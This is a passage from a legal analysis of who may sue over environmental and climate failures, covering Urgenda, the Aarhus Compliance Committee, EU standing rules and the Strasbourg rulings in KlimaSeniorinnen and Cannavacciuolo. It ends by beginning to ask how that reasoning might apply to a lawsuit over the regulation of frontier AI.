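Urgenda, a Dutch foundation, asked a court to order the state to cut greenhouse gas emissions faster. The Dutch Civil Code allows a foundation or association to sue to protect the similar interests of other people if its statutes include that purpose. But under the European Convention on Human Rights, an applicant to the Strasbourg court must have victim status, meaning that the alleged violation affects the applicant personally. The district court in The Hague accepted in 2015 that Urgenda could not rely on the rights to life and to private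 and family life, because a foundation has no body or family. It still ordered the cuts, based on the state's duty of care under Dutch law.

The appeal court disagreed in 2018, ruling that Urgenda could rely on human rights, and the Dutch Supreme Court upheld its decision in December 2019. Although applicants to the court in Strasbourg must have victim status, Dutch law determines who may invoke the same rights in a Dutch court, and the Civil Code let Urgenda do so for the residents of the Netherlands. The Supreme Court also found that combining their interests in one lawsuit was efficient and in keeping with Article 9(3) of the Aarhus Convention. The district court had dismissed the claims of 886 citizens who sued alongside Urgenda because they had no sufficient separate interest. The state had to reduce emissions by at least 25% from their 1990 level by the end of 2020.

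In Ireland, the non-profit company Friends of the Irish Environment challenged the government's 2017 plan for reducing emissions in a lawsuit known as *Climate Case Ireland*. It argued that the plan violated the rights to life and bodily integrity under the Irish constitution, as well as rights under the European Convention on Human Rights. The Supreme Court held in July 2020 that the organisation could not bring these rights claims, because a company does not have the rights itself and generally may not assert those of others. Irish law allows exceptions, for instance if the people concerned would find it very hard to sue, but the organisation had not explained why individuals could not have brought this case.

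It still won. An Irish statute of 2015 required the plan to specify how the country would reach a low-carbon economy by 2050, and the Supreme Court quashed the plan because it was too vague about the later decades. This argument did not require a personal right, because it concerned whether the plan complied with the statute.

The two cases correspond fairly closely to the two kinds of failure to regulate. The Irish government had not properly applied a law that parliament had passed, and an organisation with no rights of its own could hold it to that law. Urgenda asked for more than any Dutch statute then required, so it had to base the duty on human rights, and that argument succeeded because the Civil Code let a foundation speak for the population. A group in a country without such a provision may need to recruit individual claimants before it can argue that its government has a duty to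 legislate. The Dutch provision is also unusual in not being specific to the environment, so a foundation concerned with another kind of risk could rely on it too.

### New rulings on public participation

In the first of two recent wind-farm cases about consultation on permits, an environmental association, Petón do Lobo, challenged the consent for a wind farm in Galicia, in north-western Spain. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on 1 August 2025 that the authorities did not have to consult the public again after receiving reports from other specialist bodies, provided people had been able to take part early and in a meaningful way, as the trade publication Strategic Energy reported. Legal uncertainty had held up 92 wind farms in the region, with an estimated investment of €3 billion. The wind industry was relieved, but Adega, a Galician campaign group, told Insurance Journal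 (2025) that the ruling went against "real and effective public participation". Petón do Lobo had no trouble getting into court, but EU law did not require the second consultation it wanted.

The second ruling, which the Court issued on 24 September 2026, favoured the public. The Brussels Times' *EU court scrutinises lack of public participation in Walloon wind-farm expansion* describes the dispute, which concerned ten turbines in Leuze-en-Hainaut, in the Belgian region of Wallonia. The authorities had extended the wind farm's permit by ten years without a public inquiry, as Belgian law allowed. A local resident challenged the extension, and Belgium's Council of State asked the Court whether the Aarhus Convention applied.

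The Court held that extending a permit changes the terms on which the activity may continue, because the permit's length is one of those terms. The technology and the surroundings can change over the life of a permit, so an authority may need to reconsider conditions that were reasonable when it granted the permit. National legislation therefore may not exclude public participation from all such extensions.

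This makes it harder for an authority to treat its first approval as final, which would help people living beside an ageing chemical plant or reactor. But the Court did not require a consultation every time. The Convention applies its participation rules to updated operating conditions only "where appropriate", and the Council of State must decide whether the extension in Leuze-en-Hainaut required consultation.

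## The Compliance Committee and access to the EU's own courts

The Court of Justice of the European Union expects national judges to hear environmental organisations even if that means disapplying a statute. It is much stricter about lawsuits against the EU's own institutions. An organisation that believes an EU regulation breaks environmental law can almost never ask the EU courts to annul it. In 2008 one such organisation complained to the Compliance Committee, which took nine years to reach its final findings.

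### How a complaint proceeds

The parties to the Aarhus Convention set up the Compliance Committee at their first meeting, in Lucca, Italy, in October 2002, according to the Committee's *Report of the Compliance Committee* (2005). Its nine members are independent experts who work without pay. Individuals, organisations, governments and the Convention's secretariat can all submit complaints. Complainants do not have to show that the breach has harmed them, so the Committee accepts something close to an *actio popularis*.

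The Committee first decides whether a complaint is admissible. It rejects complaints that are anonymous, abusive, manifestly unreasonable or incompatible with the Convention, and it considers whether the complainant could have obtained an effective domestic remedy. Both sides then present their arguments and comment on draft findings. In its final findings, the Committee decides whether the party has breached the Convention and, if so, usually recommends changes to the party's law or practice.

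Nobody can appeal against the Committee's findings. Bechtel (2025), in *2025 Aarhus Meeting of the Parties*, explains that a government may accept them immediately. Otherwise, the Meeting of the Parties, the assembly of all the treaty's members, decides whether to endorse them. It now meets every four years. The Meeting can issue recommendations and formal cautions, but it cannot fine a state or annul a permit.

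Barritt and Leino-Sandberg describe the findings as not directly binding. But once the Meeting endorses them, they express the parties' agreement on what the treaty means, and the Vienna Convention requires anyone interpreting a treaty to take such agreement into account. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) goes further and treats endorsed findings as an official interpretation that binds every party. On either view, nobody can force a government to comply, but endorsement gives lawyers in all the other countries an authoritative reading to cite. This helps explain why governments resist endorsement even though they could ignore the findings.

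The Meeting normally decides by consensus. If consensus fails, a decision needs three-quarters of the parties present and voting. The EU controls 27 of the 48 votes, so it can block any decision about itself.

### The Plaumann test and the Carvalho case

Under the EU treaties, a private claimant who wants the EU courts to annul an act addressed to someone else must normally show that the act is of "direct and individual concern" to the claimant. Since 2009, claimants challenging some non-legislative acts have not had to show individual concern, but they must still be directly concerned, which an organisation acting for the public seldom is.

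The Court defined individual concern in 1963, when Plaumann, a German clementine importer, challenged a Commission decision that kept the import duty high. The Court held that a decision must affect claimants because of attributes peculiar to them or circumstances that set them apart from everyone else. Plaumann failed the test, even though the duty cost it money, because anyone could start importing clementines. Under later rulings, people affected by a general measure must belong to a closed group whose members were identifiable when the EU adopted the measure.

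In *Carvalho*, the EU courts applied the *Plaumann* test to climate change, a diffuse risk. More than thirty people from inside and outside the EU, together with Sáminuorra, an association representing the Indigenous Sámi in Sweden, asked the courts to annul the EU's 2018 climate legislation because it allowed too much pollution. They argued that climate change harms each person differently, so each of them was individually concerned. The General Court dismissed the claim in 2019, and the Court of Justice upheld the dismissal in 2021. The Court of Justice reasoned that neither differences in how people suffer nor an alleged violation of fundamental rights distinguishes them in the way *Plaumann* requires.

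The association also failed. An association can sue if its members could have sued individually, if EU law gives it special procedural rights, or if the act affects its own position, for example as a negotiator. Representing people who face a common danger is not enough.

The claimants called this the "Plaumann paradox", because the more people an act harms, the harder it is for any of them to challenge it. The American judges in *SCRAP* wanted to avoid this result. The test covers every field of EU law, including decisions of the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises the most capable AI models.

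The Court answered in *Carvalho* that a looser test would make the treaty's wording meaningless and give everyone standing. *The End of Plaumann in Climate Litigation* calls this argument circular, because the treaty mentions individual concern but does not contain the Court's definition of it. In 2002 Francis Jacobs, an Advocate General who advised the Court, proposed that a substantial adverse effect on a claimant's interests should be enough. That reading fits the treaty's words reasonably well, and it would still exclude people who merely disapprove of an act.

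The Court's better argument is that claimants have an alternative route through national courts. A claimant can challenge a national measure that rests on an EU act, and the national judge, who cannot declare the EU act invalid, can refer the question of its validity to the Court of Justice. But this route requires a national measure to challenge and a judge who doubts the EU act's validity. The Commission has acknowledged that such references are very rare.

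### The complaint against the EU

ClientEarth complained to the Committee about this lack of access in 2008. In April 2011 the Committee warned that the EU would breach the Convention if its courts kept their strict test and no administrative procedure compensated for it.

The EU already had such a procedure, internal review, in which an organisation asks an EU body to reconsider its own act or omission before going to court. The Aarhus Regulation, which applies the Convention to the EU's institutions, introduced it in 2006, but only for acts "of individual scope" adopted under environmental law. Hadjiyianni (2026), in *Balancing EU Autonomy and International Obligations*, reports that the Commission found about 80% of the requests it received between 2007 and 2020 wholly or partly inadmissible, more than half of them because the act was not of individual scope. For example, organisations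 could not request a review when the Commission extended its approval of the weedkiller glyphosate, because the approval applied generally. Under *Plaumann*, they could not challenge such general acts in court either.

In March 2017 the Committee found that the EU was in breach of Article 9(3) and 9(4) because neither the procedure nor the case law gave the public an adequate way to challenge EU acts.

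The EU tried to soften the outcome by asking the other parties to "take note of" the findings rather than endorse them, and to delete recommendations concerning the Court. It argued that the Committee should consider the special nature of the EU's legal order, in which political institutions cannot tell the Court how to interpret the treaties. The other parties did not agree when they met in Budva, Montenegro, that September, but the EU had the votes to block a decision, so they postponed it until 2021.

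The EU's point about judicial independence is correct, but it also applies to most of the other parties. Belgium could not give its judges orders either, yet the Committee still expected it to change its law if the judges did not change their approach. Hadjiyianni quotes Michal Bobek, then an Advocate General, who argued that what the Court demands of national courts "must also be required of the EU Courts". Article 47 of the Charter, on which the Court relied in *Protect*, binds the EU's institutions too.

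The delay did lead to reform. In 2018 the Council, where national ministers meet, asked the Commission for a study of the options, and in October 2020 the Commission proposed amending the Aarhus Regulation. Its draft excluded acts that needed further implementing measures. The Committee criticised this exception, and the legislature dropped it. The EU adopted the amendment in October 2021, and the Meeting of the Parties endorsed the findings later that month.

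### Internal review after the 2021 amendment

An environmental organisation can request internal review if it is independent and non-profit, has environmental protection as its primary objective and has existed for more than two years. Since April 2023 other members of the public may also make a request, through a lawyer or a qualifying organisation, on one of two grounds. They can show that the act impairs their rights and affects them directly in comparison with the public at large, or they can show a sufficient public interest and gather the support of at least 4,000 people from at least five member states, with at least 250 from each. By late 2025 the Commission had received no requests on either ground.

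The reform did more to widen the range of acts open to review. A request can now concern any non-legislative act that has legal and external effects and may contravene environmental law, whatever the act's purpose, or a failure to adopt such an act. Organisations have used the procedure to challenge annual fishing quotas and lists of cross-border energy projects. The procedure still does not cover guidance without legal effects, although the Committee sees no basis in the Convention for that exclusion.

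The organisation has eight weeks to submit its request, which must set out facts or legal arguments that raise serious doubts about the act. If the institution refuses, the organisation can go to the General Court without satisfying the *Plaumann* test. But the judges examine the institution's reply rather than the original act. The organisation may not add new grounds, and on complex scientific questions the judges intervene only if the institution has made a manifest error. If the organisation wins, the judges annul the refusal and leave the act in force.

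A case about tuna fishing shows the limits of such a victory. The Commission had objected to an international resolution on fish aggregating devices, which are floating objects that attract fish, and had dismissed a request by the French organisation Bloom to review that objection. Agence Europe's *European Commission is asked to reconsider its objection to tuna protection measure* reports that the General Court overturned the dismissal in July 2025. Bloom won the right to have its request considered, but the ruling did not withdraw the objection.

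The Committee had also considered that judges should be able to review the substance of the original act, but the 2021 amendment did not change this part of the procedure. Organisations are nevertheless using the procedure more often. The Commission registered 48 requests in the fourteen years before the reform and 69 between December 2021 and July 2025, and it now rejects a larger share on their merits instead of declaring them inadmissible. None of the 48 earlier requests led it to amend or withdraw an act, which is perhaps unsurprising because the Commission was reviewing its own work.

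### The dispute over state aid

The Aarhus Regulation also excludes the Commission's decisions on state aid, meaning government subsidies to companies. Member states need the Commission's approval for most large subsidies, and its decisions can determine whether a power station is built. Two Austrian organisations, Ökobüro and GLOBAL 2000, complained to the Committee after the Commission approved British support for the Hinkley Point C nuclear plant. In March 2021 the Committee found that the EU had breached the Convention by giving the public no way to challenge state aid decisions for violating environmental law.

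The EU replied that the Committee should treat it differently from other parties because of its institutional structure. In October 2021 it persuaded the Meeting to postpone endorsement, as it had done in 2017. In May 2025 the Commission created a separate review procedure for state aid. Environmental organisations can now ask the Commission to reconsider aid it approved after a formal investigation, if the subsidised activity, or a part of the measure inseparable from the aid's purpose, breaches EU environmental law.

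The Commission makes only about 12 to 18 such decisions a year, because it approves most aid without a formal investigation. Hadjiyianni also points out that much of the detail, including the right to go to court afterwards, is in a code of practice that is not legally binding. Even so, the Committee concluded in a draft report that the EU had followed its recommendation to allow challenges to decisions taken after formal investigations. The Meeting of the Parties adopted its decision on the EU's compliance in November 2025, ten years after the complaint.

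### GLAN and CAN-Europe: a target fixed by the legislature

Like the Convention, the Aarhus Regulation exempts legislatures, so nobody can request internal review of a law. When Global Legal Action Network (GLAN) and Climate Action Network Europe (CAN-Europe) objected to the Commission's national emission limits, they tried to challenge a law through the decision that implemented it.

The European Climate Law requires the EU to cut its net greenhouse gas emissions by at least 55% between 1990 and 2030. Another regulation sets a related target for certain sectors, and the Commission calculates how much each member state may emit in them each year. In August 2023 the organisations asked the Commission to review its latest calculation. They argued that 55% was less than the EU's fair share under the Paris Agreement, that the EU should aim for 60% or even 65%, and that the Commission's 2020 impact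 assessment had not considered how the target would affect fundamental rights. The Commission refused, saying it had merely done arithmetic with figures set by the legislature.

On 2 September 2026 the General Court (2026) upheld the refusal in case T-120/24. The organisations had formally challenged the calculation, but all their arguments concerned the statutory targets. The court reasoned that when the Commission implements a law, it may specify details but may not amend or supplement the law. If the Commission had used a stricter target because it thought the statutory one was unlawful, it would have taken over the role of Parliament and the Council. Internal review could not give it that power, because an institution reviewing its own act can correct only what it is able to change. In its press release, *Greenhouse gas emission allocations* (2026), the court warned that accepting such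 a request would allow the Commission "indirectly to amend legislative choices".

The impact assessment was a closer question. The court held that an organisation may rely on defects in a preparatory document when challenging the resulting act, and that the Commission had been wrong to deny this. But the 2020 assessment was preparation for legislation, so the court treated it as part of the Commission's legislative activity and therefore exempt. The Commission had also been wrong to consider only one regulation as the relevant environmental law. These errors did not change the outcome, but they led the court to order the organisations to pay only a third of the Commission's costs.

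The one other possible route was to argue before the EU courts that the general act on which the contested decision rested was itself unlawful. The Commission could not consider this argument during internal review, because only judges may do so. The organisations did not confirm until the hearing that they were relying on it, and the court found that they had not directed it against the relevant part of the refusal.

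In *EU Court rejects 2030 climate targets case on procedural grounds* (2026), GLAN complains that the Commission had not contested its claim that the EU's targets were consistent with 3°C of warming. This evidence could not help the case because the court never considered whether the targets were adequate.

Eckes and Mähönen (2026), in *Who Can Demand Justification for the EU's Climate Ambition?*, accept that the Commission may not rewrite legislation, but they criticize the judgment for closing one of the few remaining ways to ask a court whether the EU's targets are lawful. *Plaumann* prevents a direct challenge, a reference from a national court depends on finding a suitable case and a willing judge, and it is uncertain whether a better-prepared plea of illegality would succeed. They conclude that the EU cannot convincingly claim to offer a complete system of legal remedies.

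Eckes and Mähönen are particularly concerned about the EU's 2040 target. The EU's scientific advisory board recommended cutting domestic emissions by 90 to 95%. The legislature chose 90% but allowed international credits to supply up to five percentage points, so domestic cuts could be as low as 85%. They also worry that the court put the scientific basis for such choices beyond review when it exempted the impact assessment.

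The General Court was probably right about internal review, because a procedure for correcting the Commission's mistakes is poorly suited to overruling an elected parliament. The stronger objection is to *Plaumann*, which prevents the question from reaching judges who can annul legislation. Internal review remains useful where the Commission has some discretion. The judgment also helps claimants in those cases slightly, because the court will now fully check whether an institution has understood a request correctly.

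### The Committee's condition

Bechtel, who works for ClientEarth, counts more than 90 findings by March 2025 and credits the Committee with legal changes in Germany, the Czech Republic, the United Kingdom and the EU. Results can be slow, however, and Bechtel (2019) reported that none of the states the Committee was monitoring over access to justice had corrected its failings in the year and a half since the 2017 Meeting. The Committee, which has two full-time staff, is also slow, and in early 2025 it was still completing cases filed between 2015 and 2017.

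Some governments wanted to delay decisions about compliance when the parties met in Geneva in November 2025. According to Day, the United Kingdom first proposed postponing all the Committee's findings for four years. The Council of the European Union's *Draft position paper of the EU and its Member States* (2025) proposed holding back findings that the parties had received less than nine or twelve months earlier, which would have affected decisions on eight countries, six of them in the EU. The stated reason was that governments needed more time to study the findings. The Committee had adopted one finding against the United Kingdom only that October.

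Áine Ryall, the Committee's chair, replied that it had met every deadline the parties had set. Eleanor Sharpston, another member and a former Advocate General, told the parties that they could change the rules for the future but should not change them retrospectively. The EU then gave way. The Council of the European Union's *Eighth session of the Meeting of the Parties to the Aarhus Convention* (2025) records that the Meeting postponed only the decision on the United Kingdom and agreed to discuss the timetable before the next session. The parties had followed the same timetable at six earlier meetings, although a few weeks is a short time to study a complex finding.

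The British government also objected to the substance. The October finding concerned public consultation on draft legislation and arose from the bill that prepared the country's law for leaving the EU. Barritt and Leino-Sandberg report that Britain said endorsing the findings would amount to "constitutional upheaval". The objection has some force, because the Convention exempts legislatures and the Committee is applying it to an early stage of making laws. It applies less clearly to Britain's refusal to endorse the findings on the high cost of environmental lawsuits. No5 (2026), a barristers' chambers, notes that the dispute over costs in nuisance cases goes back to complaints from 2013, and that the Meetings of 2017 and 2021 both recorded the problem.

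Bulgaria disputes what Article 9 requires and maintains that it can comply fully without letting environmental organisations challenge certain land-use plans and permits. The Meeting issued Bulgaria a formal caution in 2017, and the draft decision for 2025 proposed to keep that caution and add a second one on public participation. Belarus went further, resisting a decision about its harassment of environmental campaigners and leaving the Convention after the Meeting put the matter to a vote in 2021.

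The Geneva meeting also had to elect members of the Committee, and the European Commission nominated an official from its legal service. Norway, Switzerland and the Committee's chair objected that members should not work for the executive of a party whose conduct they might have to judge. *Near rebellions and underhand tactics at Aarhus Convention* (Langrand, 2025) reports that the chair threatened to resign if the official was elected. The Commission withdrew the nomination and accepted a compromise candidate.

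The parties did not solve the shortage of money. At the EU's proposal, the Meeting kept contributions voluntary, although the secretariat had only about $20,000 available for 2026. The secretariat warned that it might have to stop supporting parts of the Convention's work, beginning with the mechanism that protects environmental campaigners from persecution. It said the shortage could also affect the reform of the compliance procedure. The EEB reports that when governments discussed funding again in mid-2026, many preferred to talk about cutting costs.

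## What the Strasbourg court took from the Convention in KlimaSeniorinnen

The European Court of Human Rights applies the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects individuals and contains no right to a healthy environment. The court has no power to enforce the Aarhus Convention, but it relied heavily on it in deciding whether an association could sue a state over climate change. ClientEarth, which intervened in the case, counted 52 mentions of the Aarhus Convention in the judgment. The important ones are in paragraphs 489 to 503, where the judges explain why associations may sue and on what conditions.

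### The association and its four members

Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz is a non-profit association of more than 2,000 women living in Switzerland, with an average age of 73. It campaigns and litigates for deeper cuts in greenhouse gas emissions because heatwaves are especially dangerous to older women. The association brought the case with four of its members, born between 1931 and 1942. One of them, who wore a pacemaker and had collapsed in her doctor's waiting room on a hot day in August 2015, died before the judgment.

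In November 2016 the applicants asked the Swiss government and three federal authorities to end what they considered unlawful omissions, both in making law and in carrying it out. Most of their requests were for new law, such as a target of cutting emissions to at least 25% below their 1990 level by 2020. Others concerned Switzerland's existing target of a 20% cut, which they said the authorities were not doing enough to meet.

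None of the authorities dealt with the substance of the requests, and two Swiss courts dismissed the appeals. The Federal Supreme Court reasoned that the four women were not affected intensely enough, that their action was really an *actio popularis*, and that some time remained to keep global warming below the critical limit. Neither court decided whether the association had standing.

The four women also lost in Strasbourg. Applicants there need victim status, which ordinarily means being directly affected or at real risk of it. The European Court of Human Rights reasoned that climate change affects everyone to some degree, so this test would exclude hardly anybody. It therefore required individuals to show a high intensity of exposure to climate harm, and a pressing need for individual protection because reasonable measures to reduce the harm are missing or inadequate. The judges called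 this threshold "especially high". They accepted that heatwaves had made life worse for some of the women, but did not find that any of them had a critical illness that reasonable precautions could not relieve.

Associations had done even worse in earlier cases, because the court had long held that they could not be victims of a threat to health. When Greenpeace's Luxembourg branch complained about a steelworks near its registered office, the court replied that only natural persons could suffer such a nuisance. It made an exception in *Câmpeanu v Romania* (2014), where it let an organisation apply on behalf of a dead man who had never authorised it to represent him. If the judges had kept the old rule for associations while raising the threshold for individuals, hardly anyone could have brought a climate case.

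### The Aarhus Convention as evidence

The judges began in paragraph 489 by observing that an association is sometimes the only means by which people can defend their interests against a complicated administrative decision. They thought this especially true of climate change, which is not the concern of any one group, and where the people who will suffer most may have no say in the decisions.

The court then looked for signs that European states accept such lawsuits. In paragraphs 490 and 491 it cited the Aarhus Convention's recognition that people protect the environment "both individually and in association with others", its provisions for wide access to justice, and its inclusion of environmental organisations in the public concerned. It noted, relying on UNECE's guide, that states do not have absolute discretion over the requirements organisations must meet. It also cited EU case law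 that reads Article 9(3) together with the Charter, and studies of national law, including one from 2019 that found broad standing in 13 of the 28 countries then in the EU.

The court had also surveyed 38 of the 46 member states of the Council of Europe, the organisation to which it belongs, and found that most of them let environmental associations sue if they meet certain criteria. All but five of the 46 had ratified the Aarhus Convention. The court's factsheet *Climate change* lists the exceptions as Andorra, Liechtenstein, Monaco, San Marino and Turkey.

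Amid this evidence, in paragraph 494, the judges remark that the Aarhus Convention does not cover climate litigation. Taken literally, this is too broad, because Article 9(3) surely covers breaches of a climate statute, like the one in *Climate Case Ireland*. The remark makes more sense if the judges were thinking of an association's claim that a state's whole climate policy violates human rights, which was the main part of the Swiss case. Such claims fall outside the Aarhus Convention because it gives nobody a right to sue a parliament for legislating too little.

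Even on that narrower reading, the judges relied on a treaty that did not apply to most of the case before them. They could do so because the court, which may enforce only the European Convention, tries to interpret it in harmony with the rest of international law. For this purpose, the Aarhus Convention only had to be evidence of what European states generally accept, and nearly all of them have agreed in it to let organisations enforce environmental law in national courts.

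The court's borrowing from the Aarhus Convention still works as an analogy, but it is weak evidence that states agreed to let organisations take climate policy to an international court. Switzerland objected to turning the European Convention on Human Rights into a means of enforcing climate commitments, and most of the eight governments that intervened supported Switzerland.

In paragraphs 497 to 499, the judges also gave reasons for association standing that would apply even if the Aarhus Convention did not exist. Climate cases are expensive and technically difficult, and their outcome affects many people who are not in court. Climate change is also a "common concern of humankind", its effects may be irreversible, and much of the burden will fall on later generations.

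### The test in paragraph 502

In paragraph 501 the judges used the Aarhus Convention as a model for their own test but limited how far they would follow it. They noted that it aims to increase public participation, whereas the European Convention protects individuals' rights, and that the Aarhus drafters had in mind more local environmental problems with simpler chains of cause and effect. They also objected to its very broad standing for associations, which assumes an effect on the public concerned. The Strasbourg court could not make that assumption without allowing the *actio popularis*.

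This description fits Article 9(2) better than Article 9(3), which contains no such presumption. Article 9(3) was the closer comparison because the Swiss case was not about a permit, and on that comparison the two treaties differ less than paragraph 501 suggests.

Under the Strasbourg court's test, an association must first be lawfully established in the country concerned or have standing to act there. This resembles the Aarhus Convention's requirement that organisations comply with national law, but the Strasbourg court makes the final assessment itself. If national law bars an otherwise suitable association from suing, the court may consider whether its members or other affected people could sue instead.

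The association must also be dedicated, in line with its statutes, to defending the human rights of its members or other affected people in the country. The Aarhus Convention requires only that an organisation promote environmental protection, so a society founded to look after rivers would qualify even if it had no stated interest in human rights.

The third condition is also new. The association must be "genuinely qualified and representative" to act for people who face specific threats from climate change to their lives, health or well-being. The judges will look at its membership, activities, non-profit character and governance. They will also consider whether granting standing serves the proper administration of justice, which gives them considerable discretion. Many European states already apply similar criteria to environmental organisations, but the Aarhus Convention does not itself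 require an organisation to represent anyone.

The Strasbourg test is generous on another point, because the association does not have to prove that the people it represents would qualify as victims. Without this waiver KlimaSeniorinnen would probably have failed. The judges had examined the circumstances of only four members, and had just found that the heatwaves did not affect any of them seriously enough to make her a victim. They still accepted the association as a suitable "vehicle of collective recourse" for its members, and counted in its favour that the individual women had not had access to a Swiss court.

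*Fliegenschnee v Austria*, decided on 18 November 2025, shows how far the two tests can diverge. Individuals and an environmental association had asked the Austrian authorities to ban the sale of fossil fuels, or take equally effective measures, under Austria's Trade Act. The Strasbourg court rejected all their complaints. Verfassungsblog (2026) explains that Austria had officially recognised the association, which could sue under Austrian law on environmental impact assessment. The court accepted that the association was lawfully established and existed to protect the environment, but doubted that it had a dedicated purpose of defending human rights or that it represented its members or other affected people.

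An organisation with good credentials under the Aarhus Convention can therefore fail in Strasbourg because of the wording of its statutes or its relationship with its members. Strasbourg Observers (2026) also points out that the Austrian applicants filed their case before *KlimaSeniorinnen* and had no opportunity to argue it under the new criteria. Associations founded since that judgment can write their statutes with paragraph 502 in mind, though a large campaign group may find it harder to show whom it represents.

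### Access to the Swiss courts

After granting the association standing, the court found that gaps in Switzerland's climate legislation violated Article 8 of the European Convention, the right to respect for private and family life. It also found a violation of Article 6, which guarantees access to a court for disputes about civil rights, meaning certain personal rights that national law recognises. Verfassungsblog's *Procedural Rights in Climate Cases Before the ECtHR* (2026) distinguishes procedural rules that determine who may apply to Strasbourg from procedural guarantees that a state owes people at home. Paragraph 502 belongs to the first group and Article 6 to the second.

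Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights does not entitle anyone to a court that can strike down a statute or compel parliament to pass one, a limit very like the Aarhus Convention's exclusion of legislatures. Most of the association's requests were for new legislation, so Article 6 did not require the Swiss courts to hear them. It did cover the complaint that officials were failing to carry out existing climate measures. That complaint concerned whether the government was obeying the law, and the association could connect it to a civil right because the Swiss constitution protects its members' lives and physical integrity.

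It still had to show that the lawsuit would be "directly decisive" for that right. Earlier claims about technological risk had failed to meet this requirement. In *Balmer-Schafroth v Switzerland* (1997), people living near the Mühleberg nuclear power station contested the extension of its licence. The court held that Article 6 did not apply because they had not shown that the plant exposed them personally to a danger that was serious, specific and, above all, imminent. In *Athanassoglou v Switzerland* (2000), it rejected a similar case and added that the applicants were really disputing the use of nuclear power, which it considered a question for democratic politics.

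In *KlimaSeniorinnen* the judges relaxed the requirement of imminence. They reasoned that a court may not refuse to hear a case merely because the harm is distant, if that harm is real and highly probable unless the authorities act. They also read "directly decisive" more broadly where an association seeks to correct a failure that affects many people. The four individual women still did not meet the "directly decisive" requirement, because better enforcement of existing Swiss measures would not, on its own, have had a sufficiently certain and imminent effect on any of them.

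The Strasbourg court found that the Swiss courts had given poor reasons for refusing to hear the association. They had not examined its standing, which the Strasbourg court thought deserved separate consideration whatever the position of the four women. They had also said, without properly examining the scientific evidence, that there was still time to act. The Swiss courts "did not engage seriously or at all" with the association's claim, and it had no other route to a court. The Strasbourg court concluded that this impaired the very essence of the association's right of access.

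Under the finding, a court that turns away a climate association must consider the association's position and explain the refusal, at least where the association complains that officials are ignoring existing law and can link that law to its members' rights. The finding does not oblige every state to give every climate association standing. Article 9(3) of the Aarhus Convention would have imposed nearly the same duty on courts in any case.

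### Judge Eicke's dissent and the academic replies

In an opinion annexed to the judgment, Judge Tim Eicke agreed with the majority that Switzerland had violated Article 6, though for different reasons, and disagreed with almost everything else. He accepted that climate change requires urgent action but objected to the role that the majority had given the court.

Eicke's main argument about standing is that the majority created an exception without showing that one was needed. Following the Irish Chief Justice's judgment in *Climate Case Ireland*, he would have been willing to let an association sue if no individual could ever qualify as a victim, since important rights would otherwise go unprotected. But the majority had said that these four women had not produced enough evidence, not that individuals could never qualify. Eicke called the majority's solution "the worst of both worlds" and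 argued that the court should have rejected the complaint and waited for someone who could meet the test.

He also relied on the text of Article 34 of the European Convention, which allows a non-governmental organisation to apply if it claims to be a victim itself, and does not mention organisations that sue for others. Under the new test, an association may act for its members and for "other affected individuals" who have never joined it, and need not show that any of them would be victims. In Eicke's view, this is the *actio popularis* that the majority repeatedly said it was avoiding.

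Applicants must try their national courts before going to Strasbourg, but an association may have no national remedy to try if its country does not let associations sue. Its case could then reach Strasbourg before any national judge had considered the evidence, and Eicke doubted that the court could handle such a case. An international review of one set of Swiss climate reports had needed 21 experts. States might therefore feel obliged to change their standing rules, even though the European Convention does not expressly require it. Eicke regarded this as a problem, but supporters of the Aarhus Convention would probably welcome it.

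The majority could reply that its threshold for individuals is so high that the exception was necessary in practice. This is plausible, but the judgment would have been stronger if the judges had said so. On the *actio popularis*, Eicke is right that the waiver separates the association's claim from any identified victim. But he may have overestimated how many associations would benefit, since the court turned away an officially recognised one in *Fliegenschnee*.

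Academic critics have concentrated on the court's different treatment of individuals and associations. *Consistent Inconsistencies in the ECtHR's Approach to Victim Status and Locus Standi* (2025), a case note in the *European Journal of Risk Regulation*, compares the high bar for individuals with the mostly formal criteria for associations, and considers whether earlier case law justifies letting an association represent others. *Climate Change Litigation and the Boundaries of Victim Status* welcomes standing for associations, but considers it paradoxical that the judgment effectively excludes individuals. Eicke thought the court had made standing too easy for associations to obtain, whereas this article is concerned about people who have no suitable association to join.

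What has happened to individual applicants since seems to justify that concern. Il Sole 24 Ore reports that the court rejected *Uricchio v Italy and 31 other states*, a complaint about rising temperatures and flooding in southern Italy, because it did not meet the *KlimaSeniorinnen* criteria.

### Cannavacciuolo: a rule for climate change only

In January 2025, in *Cannavacciuolo and Others v Italy*, the Strasbourg court had to decide whether associations could sue over other environmental harms. For decades, people had illegally dumped, buried and burned waste on private land in a part of Campania, in southern Italy, that is home to nearly three million people. Organised crime was often involved, and the area is known as the Terra dei Fuochi, or "Land of Fires" (Heri 2025, *Vindicating the ECtHR's Role in Environmental Matters*). Residents and five associations complained that the authorities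 had known of the danger and done too little about it.

The court found that Italy had violated the right to life, but rejected the associations' complaints by six votes to one. According to Strasbourg Observers (2025), the court allows an association to represent others only in exceptional circumstances, because the victims are too vulnerable to apply for themselves or because of the special features of climate change. The associations' members could have applied in their own names, and some of them had. According to ECHR Blog's *A Landmark Judgment* (2025), the decision confirms that the lenient test applies only to climate cases.

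Individuals, however, did much better than the four Swiss women. The Italian government had published a list of affected municipalities, and the court accepted that applicants who had lived in one of them were victims. They did not have to prove that the pollution had reached them personally or made them ill. Nine applicants failed because they, or the deceased relatives on whose behalf they complained, had lived outside the listed municipalities, in some cases just across the boundary.

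One can defend the two judgments as consistent, because individuals who can easily sue have less need of an association to sue for them. Judge Krenc, who voted with the majority in *Cannavacciuolo*, acknowledged this logic in a separate opinion but still thought the distinction between climate and pollution artificial. Widespread pollution can also affect people far away and future generations, and it seems wasteful to require a separate application from each of perhaps hundreds of thousands of residents. He was particularly troubled that an association might represent its members throughout the national proceedings and then be excluded in Strasbourg. Judge Serghides, who dissented on this point, would have applied the *KlimaSeniorinnen* test to the Italian associations.

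Opinio Juris' *Not a Leg to Stand On* (2025) argues that the two rulings have made standing in Strasbourg even less predictable. The rule is now fairly clear for climate and pollution, but less so for a risk that partly resembles both. An ordinary chamber of seven judges decided *Cannavacciuolo*, so the Grand Chamber, the larger panel that decided *KlimaSeniorinnen*, could still extend the rule.

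### Which of the court's reasons apply to frontier AI

An association that complained to the Strasbourg court about a state's failure to regulate frontier AI would have to persuade the judges to make such an extension. Some of their reasons for favouring climate associations would support its case more than others.

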